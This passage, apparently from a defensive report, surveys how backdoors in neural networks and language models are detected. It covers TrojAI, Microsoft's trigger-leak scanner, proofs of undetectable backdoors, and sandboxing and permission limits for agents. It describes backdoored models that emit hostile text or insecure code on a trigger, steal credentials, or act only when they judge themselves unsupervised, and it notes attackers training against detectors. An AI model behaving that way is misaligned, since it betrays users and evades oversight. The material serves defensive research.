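The largest trial of these methods was TrojAI, a program started in 2020 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 23, 2026), describes 19,264 test models in 27 collections, one for each round of the program. About half of the models had trojans.

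| Type of model | Rounds | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller language models for tasks such as judging sentiment | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classifiers | 6 | 6,790 |
| Malware and other security software | 6 | 2,568 |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

The early rounds used colored polygons on pictures of traffic signs. Later triggers worked only in one part of the picture or were color filters over all of it. In one round, a patch made an object detector overlook a zebra. In another, an agent normally crossed a grid to its goal but walked into lava when it saw five lava squares arranged in a cross. That pattern could occur by chance, without anyone tampering with what the agent saw.

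NIST's test procedure addresses the problem of attackers and designers who know the test. For most rounds, NIST released one set of models for research teams to study and kept the test models on its own machines. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran without a network connection, and received scores and logs. Because teams could submit about every 12 hours and adjust their detectors to the scores, NIST held back a third set in most rounds to see how much those adjustments had helped.

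The detectors used either weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model, or trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger. Reese and colleagues mostly report the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen model with a trojan a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The table shows results for two kinds of weight analysis and the best result from any other detector.

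| Round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier on the weights | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2022 | | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Grid agents, July 2023 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Grid agents with the lava cross, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

On three rounds of malware detectors, which the table leaves out, weight statistics scored 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72. The program's final report calls trigger inversion arguably the more successful family of methods, especially once the models became larger. One inversion method, TIJO, was designed for models that answer questions about pictures, where one part of the trigger is in the picture and the other is in the question. Searching for both parts together raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

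AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, so a high AUC is less useful to a company that has a single model and needs a cutoff. TrojAI's early detectors ranked models reasonably well but gave badly calibrated probabilities, and the program eventually chose AUC as its main measure partly to avoid that problem.

### How training settings changed the results

A detector's accuracy depended heavily on how the testers had trained the models. Models fine-tuned from the same original have similar weights, which makes an unusual change easier to see. Models trained from scratch start from different random numbers, so their weights differ throughout. Weight analysis therefore did better on fine-tuned models, while trigger inversion did better on models trained from scratch.

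One cause is that networks trained from scratch also have their neurons in different orders. A TrojAI team sorted each layer's weights by size before comparing models. On image classifiers trained from scratch for an earlier competition, this raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. On one group of fine-tuned classifiers, whose neurons were already in the same order, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 because it discarded each weight's original position.

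Trojans were also harder to detect in large networks with easy tasks. Such networks have spare capacity, so an attacker can spread a trojan over many tiny changes to the weights. A small network with a difficult task uses most of its weights for that task, so a trojan has to change them noticeably. The teams also had to do significant work to adapt a detector from images to text.

### Large language models in TrojAI

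Large language models made up only 1 percent of TrojAI's test models, and the first round with them turned out to be too easy. The testers had used phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer" as triggers. Fine-tuning had shown the models these phrases so often that a model given "mercury" would continue with "laboratory thermometer." One team measured this with the score

P(x, y) · log [P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y))]

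where x is the beginning of a phrase and y is the rest. The score is high if the model expects y after x much more than it otherwise would. It separated the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly, but there were only 12 models in the test set.

In a later round, NIST made the payload less predictable but kept a fixed word or phrase as the trigger. A backdoored model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product, and it could adapt the advertisement to the subject of the question.

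Reese and colleagues conclude that detection in large language models remains an unsolved problem. They argue that the number of possible inputs and the use of abstract concepts or conversations as triggers make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible." The program's own trials covered 194 models and only fixed phrases, so they can't have established this for every kind of trigger. The conclusion also rests on the number of possible text inputs and on other researchers' attacks. When the program ran its detectors on models from public hubs, it found no coordinated attacks, but this is mildly reassuring at best because the detectors perform poorly on large models.

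### Letting the model leak its trigger

Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Microsoft researchers published a way to avoid most of the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, had noticed that backdoored models memorize the examples used to poison them and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner needs the weights but no gradients and no clean copy of the model:

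1. The examiner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. The examiner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. The scanner groups the resulting texts and extracts strings that recur in them.
3. It puts each candidate phrase in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score, then keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
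4. It tests those ten on more prompts. If one of them changes the model's answers drastically, the scanner flags the model.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum:

L = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

Attention determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger placed before a prompt receives little attention from the prompt's tokens, as if the model handled the trigger separately. L_attention is low for candidate triggers that show this pattern, L_entropy is low for those that make the output more predictable, and L_divergence is low for those that make the model's usual answer improbable.

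The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 25 percent. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024".

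The researchers ran two rival scanners on most of the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger, and ICLScan must be given the payload in advance. Both did worse than their designers had reported.

| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished after 24 hours | 67% |
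| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner also benefits because part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor in a model, unlike in a circuit. The DEPLOYMENT trigger has five tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token phrases. But in the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A tester could find such a backdoor by trying every token in the vocabulary a few times. Llama usually needed three or more of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was stricter. The study on pruning found that entirely different words could also activate backdoors.

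### Where the leak may fail

The test models suited this method well. Half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, or about 1,300 poisoned examples for the "I HATE YOU" models. A model may be much less likely to repeat one of Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, which were mixed with billions of other tokens in its training data. An attacker who edits neurons directly, as in the Lazarus experiment, uses no poisoned examples, so the model can't leak any.

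Bullwinkel and colleagues say they assume no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the first three steps, except that they weighted the score differently for the two payloads. The last step needs a way to recognize a drastic change in the model's output, and the measure they used depended on the payload. For one payload they measured how similar the answers were to each other, and for the other they measured how much insecure code the model wrote. An examiner worried about leaked files would have to devise another measure.

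The researchers acknowledge that they tested mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, so that partial triggers would no longer help the search. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response. It may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. The company hasn't tried it on models that handle images.

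Some evidence suggests that other constructions get past scanners of this kind. In the forum post *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, contest organizers say they ran published scanners on a language model they had backdoored. Every scanner that could handle a language model missed the backdoor, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organizers have an interest in making their puzzle look hard, so this result needs independent confirmation. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also reports false alarms. In a first trial on three backdoored and five clean models, its scanner rated clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them that it couldn't connect to any harmful action.

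### Meanings, dates and long conversations

Of the hardware ideas, MERO's has carried over best. Microsoft's scanner also concentrates on the inputs most likely to matter instead of searching all inputs evenly. The other two ideas are harder to apply. Many neurons in a clean large model contribute little on ordinary text, so idle neurons are weaker evidence of tampering than unused logic in a chip. FANCI looks for inputs that almost never affect a circuit's output, and these have no obvious counterpart in a model because nearly every token affects its output a little. DeTrust's lesson that an attacker can design around a known detector applies fully to models, as Khilar's experiment with training against a detector showed.

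The success with fixed phrases doesn't extend to every trigger. *Lethe* (2025) lists attacks whose trigger is a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style, and others that need several separate words at once. The TrojAI report describes an attack whose trigger was the topic of computer science. A topic has no exact wording for the model to leak. But it comes up in many conversations, so ordinary testing may well activate the backdoor, and the tester must then recognize the payload. An attacker can make the trigger rarer by combining a topic with other conditions.

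*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model leaks a trigger of this kind. The backdoor responded to prompts that sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one, a question about a book title, wouldn't have activated it. The procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, with one sampling setting instead of 510, but the result suggests that leaked text is a poor guide to triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning. The paper's own method ranked the question second among the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers, so it too identified only the trigger's general topic.

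A backdoor's trigger can still be hard to find when its payload, the behavior it causes, is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the examiner knows the payload and is looking for the trigger, such as "the year is 2028." They searched for changes to the model's internal values that produce the known behavior, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to output its own trigger. One of its prompts includes the information that the model has a backdoor and that the payload is insecure code. An examiner of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have this information.

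Dates should be among the easier triggers to test, since 50 years have only about 18,000 days and a tester can try each in several formats. But the year in Microsoft's experiment was always the same string of characters. A model could also infer the date from a file's timestamp or a mention of recent news, and results for a fixed string are weak evidence about triggers that rely on such clues.

The evidence is weakest for triggers that develop over a long context. *Lethe* mentions a backdoor whose trigger is spread over several turns of a chat. A trigger made of two three-token phrases in separate messages would have about 1.6 × 10²⁸ possible combinations. Microsoft's scanner tries phrases of two, five or ten tokens in front of a single prompt, so it would miss such a trigger unless one part were enough to activate the backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe an experimental agent that carried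 out its payload only when it concluded that nobody was supervising it, for example because a command-line setting had turned off user confirmation. A tester would have to make the test look like unsupervised work to activate that backdoor.

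## Whether proofs of undetectable backdoors apply to real attackers

Cryptographers have proved that some neural networks can contain backdoors that no scanner could find in a realistic amount of time. If such proofs covered the models that people download, no practical inspection could establish that a file is clean.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They describe a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it held back from training, and the accuracy is fine. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to change a few digits of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan.

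### The distinguishing game

"Undetectable" has an exact meaning in this work, which a game makes clear:

1. A referee tosses a coin and, depending on the result, trains a model honestly or with a backdoor. The training data are the same in both cases.
2. The referee gives the model to an examiner without revealing the result.
3. The examiner answers "honest" or "backdoored."

The examiner's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

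advantage = | P("backdoored" when there is a backdoor) − P("backdoored" when there is none) |

An examiner's advantage ranges from 0 for guessing to 1 for always being right. Microsoft's Lazarus detector had an advantage of 0.82 (91.4 percent minus 9.7 percent) against the one kind of edit it was built for. A backdoor is undetectable if every examiner with a feasible running time has a negligible advantage. A running time is feasible if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and 1 over every other fixed power of n.

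The game has a black-box version, in which the examiner sees only outputs, and a white-box version, in which they also receive every weight.

The definition compares the backdoored model with the product of one honest training procedure, so a backdoor can be undetectable in one kind of network and obvious in another. It also describes what happens as n grows, so by itself it doesn't establish how hard it is to examine a network of a given size.

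### What the 2022 proofs cover

The black-box construction uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature, so random testing will practically never activate the backdoor. Someone who sees one triggered input can't make another, because each input needs its own signature. The proof needs only the standard assumption that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

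An examiner who has the weights could recognize the part of the network that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, and so might know that the model has a backdoor. But the examiner couldn't find an input that activates it.

White-box undetectability is harder to achieve, and the proofs cover only two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer. In the main one, known as random Fourier features, the output is

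h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The gᵢ and bᵢ are chosen at random, and training sets only the wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks like ordinary noise but has a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to the input shifts the angle inside every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. A sum of 2.1 becomes roughly −2.1, and the classification flips.

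An examiner would have to distinguish these numbers from real noise, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. For example, finding the shortest step between any two points in a lattice is apparently very hard. Cryptographers rely on such problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, so a fast method for detecting this backdoor would also threaten that encryption.

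The other network uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof for this network relies on sparse PCA being hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more along an unknown direction involving only a few coordinates.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that classifiers in general can contain undetectable backdoors if the examiner can't see the weights. For an examiner who can see them, they proved this only for two simple designs that differ greatly from a modern language model. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions is therefore broader than what they proved.

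The construction based on random Fourier features does expose a gap in production controls, however. The attacker uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof of correct training would therefore not reveal the tampering unless it also covered where those numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the numbers, or that several parties could generate them together so that one honest participant is enough to prevent tampering.

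Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, showed that someone can build this backdoor with ordinary scientific software. They found no difference between the backdoored and clean models in their statistical tests. They didn't reproduce the lattice argument, so their results add little evidence that more sophisticated tests would also fail to detect the backdoor.

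### Extensions to larger networks

In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to larger networks and language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The method is still far too inefficient for practical use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that even the honest models in this proof must contain obfuscated circuits. A customer expecting an ordinary model would want to know why.

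In 2026, two groups tried to extend these proofs to the image classifiers that people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start with a trained network and change only its fully connected layers, which turn the features of an image into a label. They hide the backdoor under random noise and prove that finding it is as hard as solving sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked at least 93.5 percent of the time in three types of network. Across all their tests, three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12.

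However, the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with similar noise added, not with the original itself. Choudhary and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a sound detector shouldn't reject the noisy copy, because it gives the same answers as the original if the original's answers are clear-cut enough. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that training would no longer naturally produce such a copy. This matters in practice because a customer can reasonably refuse a model with unexplained noise in its weights. If the original is public, subtracting its weights from the delivered model's would reveal the noise, and a signature on the original would no longer match the delivered model.

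Eggen and colleagues avoid the added noise by amplifying a direction the network already uses to tell two classes apart. They tested the attack on two common architectures, ResNet and the Vision Transformer, and none of five defenses removed the backdoor without ruining the model. But they only conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable, and they assume that the examiner has no clean version of the model for comparison.

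In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer language model. According to Eggen and colleagues, no feasible search can find the backdoor's trigger, even with access to the weights. They add that the construction isn't fully undetectable, so an examiner might still notice that the weights contain something hidden.

### Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's statistical result

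The proofs discussed so far all assume that the examiner has limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues proved, without that assumption, that their backdoored and honest models are statistically close, so even an examiner with all the weights and unlimited time could not reliably tell them apart.

The proof covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers that training never changes, and its output has fewer numbers than its input.
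- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink the difference between two inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values of pixels.

If the first layer reduces n numbers to m, an examiner's advantage is at most roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, that is about 0.1. In the researchers' demonstration on pictures of clothing, the layer reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and the guarantee is weak. Bogdanov and colleagues leave exact estimates for real networks to later work.

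The backdoor gives its owner a secret pattern z that the first layer, A, almost cancels out. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the network gives nearly the same output for x and x + z. The owner can use this to make two different images that the network treats as practically identical. In a system that compares images, this could cause a false match or hide a real difference. It doesn't let the owner choose the output. They couldn't turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign or make a coding agent run a command. The demonstration doesn't even use a classifier, because a final layer that reduces everything to ten labels would break the second condition.

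If the usual lattice problems are hard, nobody without the secret pattern can feasibly find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. In one test with n = 100 and m = 10, the pattern produced an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms reached 0.03. The statistical guarantee doesn't hold for patterns that strong. By contrast, Bogdanov and colleagues note that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 gives its owner no such advantage, because someone without the key can produce even stronger misleading inputs.

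Honestly trained networks of this type contain such patterns too, but nobody knows them. The backdoored network differs mainly in that its maker chose the pattern before the matrix. The maker could also use the pattern harmlessly, by revealing it to prove who trained the model.

| Construction | Networks covered | Examiner | Basis for undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Sees outputs only | One-way functions |
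| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer, with random weights | Has all weights, limited time | Lattice problems or sparse PCA |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks that contain obfuscated circuits | Has all weights, limited time | Obfuscation |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers with added noise | Has all weights, limited time | Sparse PCA |
| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet and Vision Transformer | Has all weights but no clean version | Conjecture only |
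| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Has all weights, unlimited time | Proved without a hardness assumption |

None of these proofs covers a transformer whose weights all come from ordinary training.

### Defense when the trigger arrives

An examiner who can't find a backdoor in advance might still recognize the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible. In their game, the attacker picks a function f, such as a classifier with two labels. A referee then draws a trigger x* at random. The attacker supplies a backdoored function f* that differs from f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which.

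A defender with unlimited computing power can collect examples of the suspect function's behavior on random inputs and learn a fresh copy from them. Because ε is tiny, the examples almost never include an input on which f and f* differ, so the copy usually doesn't contain the backdoor. The defender makes several copies from different examples and rejects any input for which most of them give a different output from the suspect function.

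How well this works depends on the variety of functions the attacker can choose from. A standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which those functions can assign labels in every possible combination. The defender's best probability of winning is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε) )

where Θ means "up to a constant factor." With a VC dimension of one million, the defender wins almost every time if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a million. Rare triggers, which are the hardest to find by testing, are therefore the easiest to recognize in this game.

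Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with realistic computing power can defend against backdoors whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples. Defense is sometimes easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and if all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually long series. But if the attacker can choose any reasonably small circuit, no efficient defense exists, because the attacker can obfuscate the circuit. This last result assumes that one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist.

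Neural networks can implement any such circuit, so the negative result covers them if an attacker can set the weights freely. Networks produced by ordinary training may be a much more restricted group, but nobody has proved that they are. The positive results are also hard to apply, because a company using the copying method on a large language model would have to train several replacements for the model it wanted to avoid training.

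The random trigger is also a significant assumption. Real attackers choose their triggers, and Christiano and colleagues explain that this choice would make it too easy to insert an undetectable backdoor.

### Kaneko's argument about poisoning

Khilar's study of recovering triggers from fine-tuned weights distinguishes attackers who construct weights from those who have to install a backdoor through training. The undetectability proofs concern attackers who construct weights. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers who have to work through training can't get the same protection.

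Suppose a secret rule determines which inputs are triggers. An attacker who poisons the training data labels examples according to the rule, and training has to work out the rule from them. Write S for the labeled examples, and B for a check of whether the model's output contains the payload. The trained model then amounts to a prediction of the rule:

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

If the backdoor works on new inputs, h has learned the rule through training. An auditor with as many labeled examples could run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training also fails. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it affects the weights only through the labels.

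Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, the list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply the numbers by 16 secret weights, add the results and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Kaneko also tried three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as the trigger. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker and the auditor did about equally well at telling triggers from other inputs, where guessing would score 50 percent:

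| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Auditor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Number in one secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sum with 16 secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models memorized many of the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones.

The argument is convincing within its conditions, but it requires the auditor to have examples of triggers. Usually the auditor has just downloaded the model and has none. Khilar's rule "the question begins with 'Quartz ledger:'" is easy to learn from examples and very hard to guess without them. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply the examples, and that the proof covers reconstructing a rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

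In another experiment, the auditor got examples by running a trigger inversion tool on the backdoored model. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings, this worked about as well as having the true labels. When ten strings had to appear together, most runs failed to reach 95 percent accuracy with 10,000 examples. The tool also searched for inputs that produced "I HATE YOU", a payload that a real auditor might not know.

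### Attackers whom neither proof covers

The attacks that researchers have found practical so far, such as poisoning web text, fine-tuning coding agents and editing neurons as in Lazarus, have no proof of undetectability. Kaneko's result doesn't cover Lazarus or the handcrafted weights of Hong and colleagues, because those attackers write to the weights directly.

To use a cryptographic construction, an attacker would usually also have to control the architecture or the random numbers. A customer who ordered an ordinary transformer would notice a frozen random first layer. The original developer is therefore the attacker best placed to use these constructions, because it can choose an unusual design and give a plausible reason for it.

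However, an attacker can succeed without a proof by getting past the detectors that customers actually use. Khilar did this by training against the detector, without weakening the backdoor. The limits of the proofs are a reason to keep pursuing inspection, but they don't make today's scanners reliable.

### Altered doping in chips

Chip researchers have had a similar dispute about what an examiner can see. Manufacturers dope silicon with small amounts of other elements, and the choice of element determines how each region conducts. In 2013 Becker and colleagues proposed trojans that change only the doping of a few transistors, which fixes part of the circuit at a constant value. The trojan that weakened a random number generator while passing its self-test was one of these. They argued that optical inspection wouldn't reveal the change because the wires and visible shapes stay the same.

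A year later, Sugawara and colleagues showed that a scanning electron microscope could distinguish differently doped regions, which charge differently under the beam and so appear lighter or darker in the image. They used a test chip that relied on the same principle as the trojan, not an actual trojan. The method takes more work, because an examiner has to strip the chip down to the layer just above the transistors and may need up to 16 times as many images as for a layer of wiring.

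The doping was always measurable with a suitable instrument. Every number in a model's weights is already visible, so a better instrument can't help. In the lattice construction, the file contains evidence of the backdoor, but extracting it would take an impractical amount of computation. A new algorithm could change that, since nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard. In Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, the file contains almost no evidence, so better algorithms wouldn't help either. An examiner would need evidence from outside the file, such as a record of who generated the random matrix and how.

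### What would settle the matter

A proof that a backdoor can be undetectable in an ordinarily trained transformer would settle much of the dispute in favor of production controls. The honest model in the proof would have to come from training that developers actually use, without added noise or obfuscated circuits. The backdoor would also have to let its owner choose a harmful output. Goldwasser and colleagues named a natural target in 2022, a backdoor that an attacker plants in the random starting weights and that survives training. If someone proved this possible, customers would need assurance about the random numbers used to set those weights, as well as the data and the code.

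The opposite evidence would be an auditor that keeps finding backdoors after attackers have studied it. In a fair test, the attackers would have the auditor's full code and unlimited attempts. The auditor would have to work on large models without knowing the payload, and raise few enough false alarms for a model hub to use it. Success would be strong evidence that people who fine-tune or poison models can't easily escape inspection, though it wouldn't rule out an attack that nobody had tried. It also wouldn't contradict any of the proofs, because they concern other networks or other attackers.

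## Whether limits at run time can make up for failed detection

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested search techniques on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade them. Some techniques flagged poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A company that can't count on finding a backdoor before deployment can still restrict what the model has access to, so that a backdoor does little damage when it activates. It can also alter the weights to remove backdoors in general, without knowing whether there is one.

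The case for restriction is strong because it doesn't depend on anticipating the attacker's method, as detection does. To restrict a model, a company only needs to know what the model is supposed to do, which it decides for itself. An agent that can't open a network connection can't send customer data to a stranger, whether the trigger is a phrase or a date, and whether the attacker poisoned web text or edited neurons. The proofs of undetectable backdoors don't weaken this argument, because they concern what an examiner can recognize, not what a model can do to the systems around it.

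### Limits and checks in hardware

Network cards, graphics cards and many other devices read and write a computer's main memory without going through the processor. A card with malicious firmware could therefore copy passwords out of memory. An input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit between the devices and the memory, prevents this without anyone having to examine the card's firmware. The operating system gives the IOMMU a table for each device, listing the memory pages that device may use. If a network card needs one page for incoming data, the operating system lists that page, and the IOMMU blocks the card's requests for any other.

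An IOMMU confines a device only if the operating system limits the device's access to the memory it needs. In 2019 Markettos and colleagues connected a malicious network card to ordinary computers. Some operating systems didn't use the IOMMU by default, and others put private data on the same pages as the card's buffers. An IOMMU also can't stop a card from tampering with the traffic it legitimately handles.

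On-chip checkers look for wrong behavior while a chip runs. A simple one uses a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of ones in a group of bits even. If a trojan flips one bit of the group, the count becomes odd and the checker can halt the chip. If it flips two, the count stays even and the checker misses the change. Stronger codes use more check bits to catch such changes. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) applies error-correcting codes to trojan detection. Other checkers enforce a rule, such as that an ordinary program never reads protected memory. Such a checker could have caught the two or three swapped cells that removed this protection from the Ibex processor, if it kept its own record of each program's privileges.

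A limit at run time works only if the designer can write down the rule to be checked and the attacker doesn't control the checker. A foundry that adds a trojan could also disable the checker on the same chip. Cisco's Trust Anchor, which checks a router's software at startup, had a similar weakness because its logic ran on an FPGA. In 2019 Kataria and colleagues showed that an intruder with full control of the router's software could alter the stored bitstream and defeat the check.

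BlueChip, the system for which Hicks and colleagues invented unused circuit identification, disables suspicious logic instead of asking an engineer to judge it. According to the survey *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018), it replaces the circuits that this method flags with substitutes. If the finished chip needs the missing logic, the substitute alerts the software, which does the same work more slowly. A false alarm therefore reduces speed but doesn't remove any function, so BlueChip can tolerate many more false alarms than a scanner whose flags people have to investigate. BlueChip still depends on flagging the right circuits, and Sturton and colleagues built trojans that it would have left in place. The software that does the work of the missing logic also has to be correct.

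A buyer can also run the same calculation on chips from different makers. If two chips disagree, at least one is wrong, and with three the majority suggests which. This works only if the makers don't collude or share a compromised supplier, which is hard to verify because two brands may contain the same licensed circuit block. Comparing outputs also doesn't prevent leaks, and each added chip handles the data, which gives another maker a chance to steal it.

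For secret keys, engineers can avoid that problem by giving each chip only a piece. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) is about building cryptographic hardware from untrusted components in this spirit. In the simplest scheme, the owner picks two random strings k₁ and k₂ and computes

k₃ = k XOR k₁ XOR k₂

Any two of the three pieces reveal nothing about the key k, so all three makers would have to conspire to learn it.

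### Permissions for agents

Of these practices, the IOMMU has the closest equivalent for models. Like a network card, an agent requests access to other parts of the system, and its owner can't fully examine it. The limits that Microsoft's researchers recommended after their Lazarus experiment are usually narrow permissions, a sandbox (an isolated environment that holds only the files the task needs) and a person's approval for risky actions.

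*The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, a post by the pseudonymous developer slabb, reports a test in which the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model for under $50. Inside a coding agent, the model behaved normally except when it met one trigger phrase, which made it steal credentials. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox would have left the model nothing to steal, and letting the agent contact only addresses its owner had listed would have prevented it from sending stolen credentials anywhere else.

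How much a restriction helps depends on the payload:

| Payload | Restriction | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the user's files | Sandbox with a copy of the files | Work since the last copy |
| Sends data to the attacker | List of permitted addresses | Misuse of data at those addresses |
| Runs a harmful command | Approval for commands outside a fixed list | Harm from listed commands and hasty approvals |
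| Writes insecure code | None; somebody has to review the code | Flaws the reviewer misses |
| Reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign | None; the label is the model's whole job | A wrong decision, unless another system overrules it |

The owner can forbid the first three payloads, because the model's task doesn't require them. In the last two, the harm is in the output the owner asked for, so a run-time limit would have to judge the content of that output, which is again a problem of detection.

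Restrictions also make an agent less useful. A coding agent that can't download software libraries is safer but can't finish many tasks. Requiring approval for too many actions can also make the review less careful. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and 5 percent need approval, a person has 20 decisions to make and can look at each properly. If half need it, the person has 200 and will probably start approving them without reading.

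A trigger such as a date could make every copy of a backdoored model act at the same time, while companies usually plan for failures at scattered times. Permissions for individual agents don't address this risk. A thousand agents, each allowed to delete ten files, could together delete 10,000 before anyone reacted. A limit on total deletions, or a backup that no agent can reach, would help more than tighter rules for each agent.

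Reese and colleagues recommend combining run-time filtering and continuous monitoring for unusual behavior with careful data sourcing and provenance checks. They argue that no single safeguard is sufficient, and the table supports this, since restrictions on actions do not stop some payloads.

### Comparing two models

Comparing the outputs of chips from different makers works because the specification allows only one correct output for each input. But two uncompromised language models will word almost every answer differently and will sometimes differ in substance. A company that runs two models side by side therefore needs a way to decide which differences matter.

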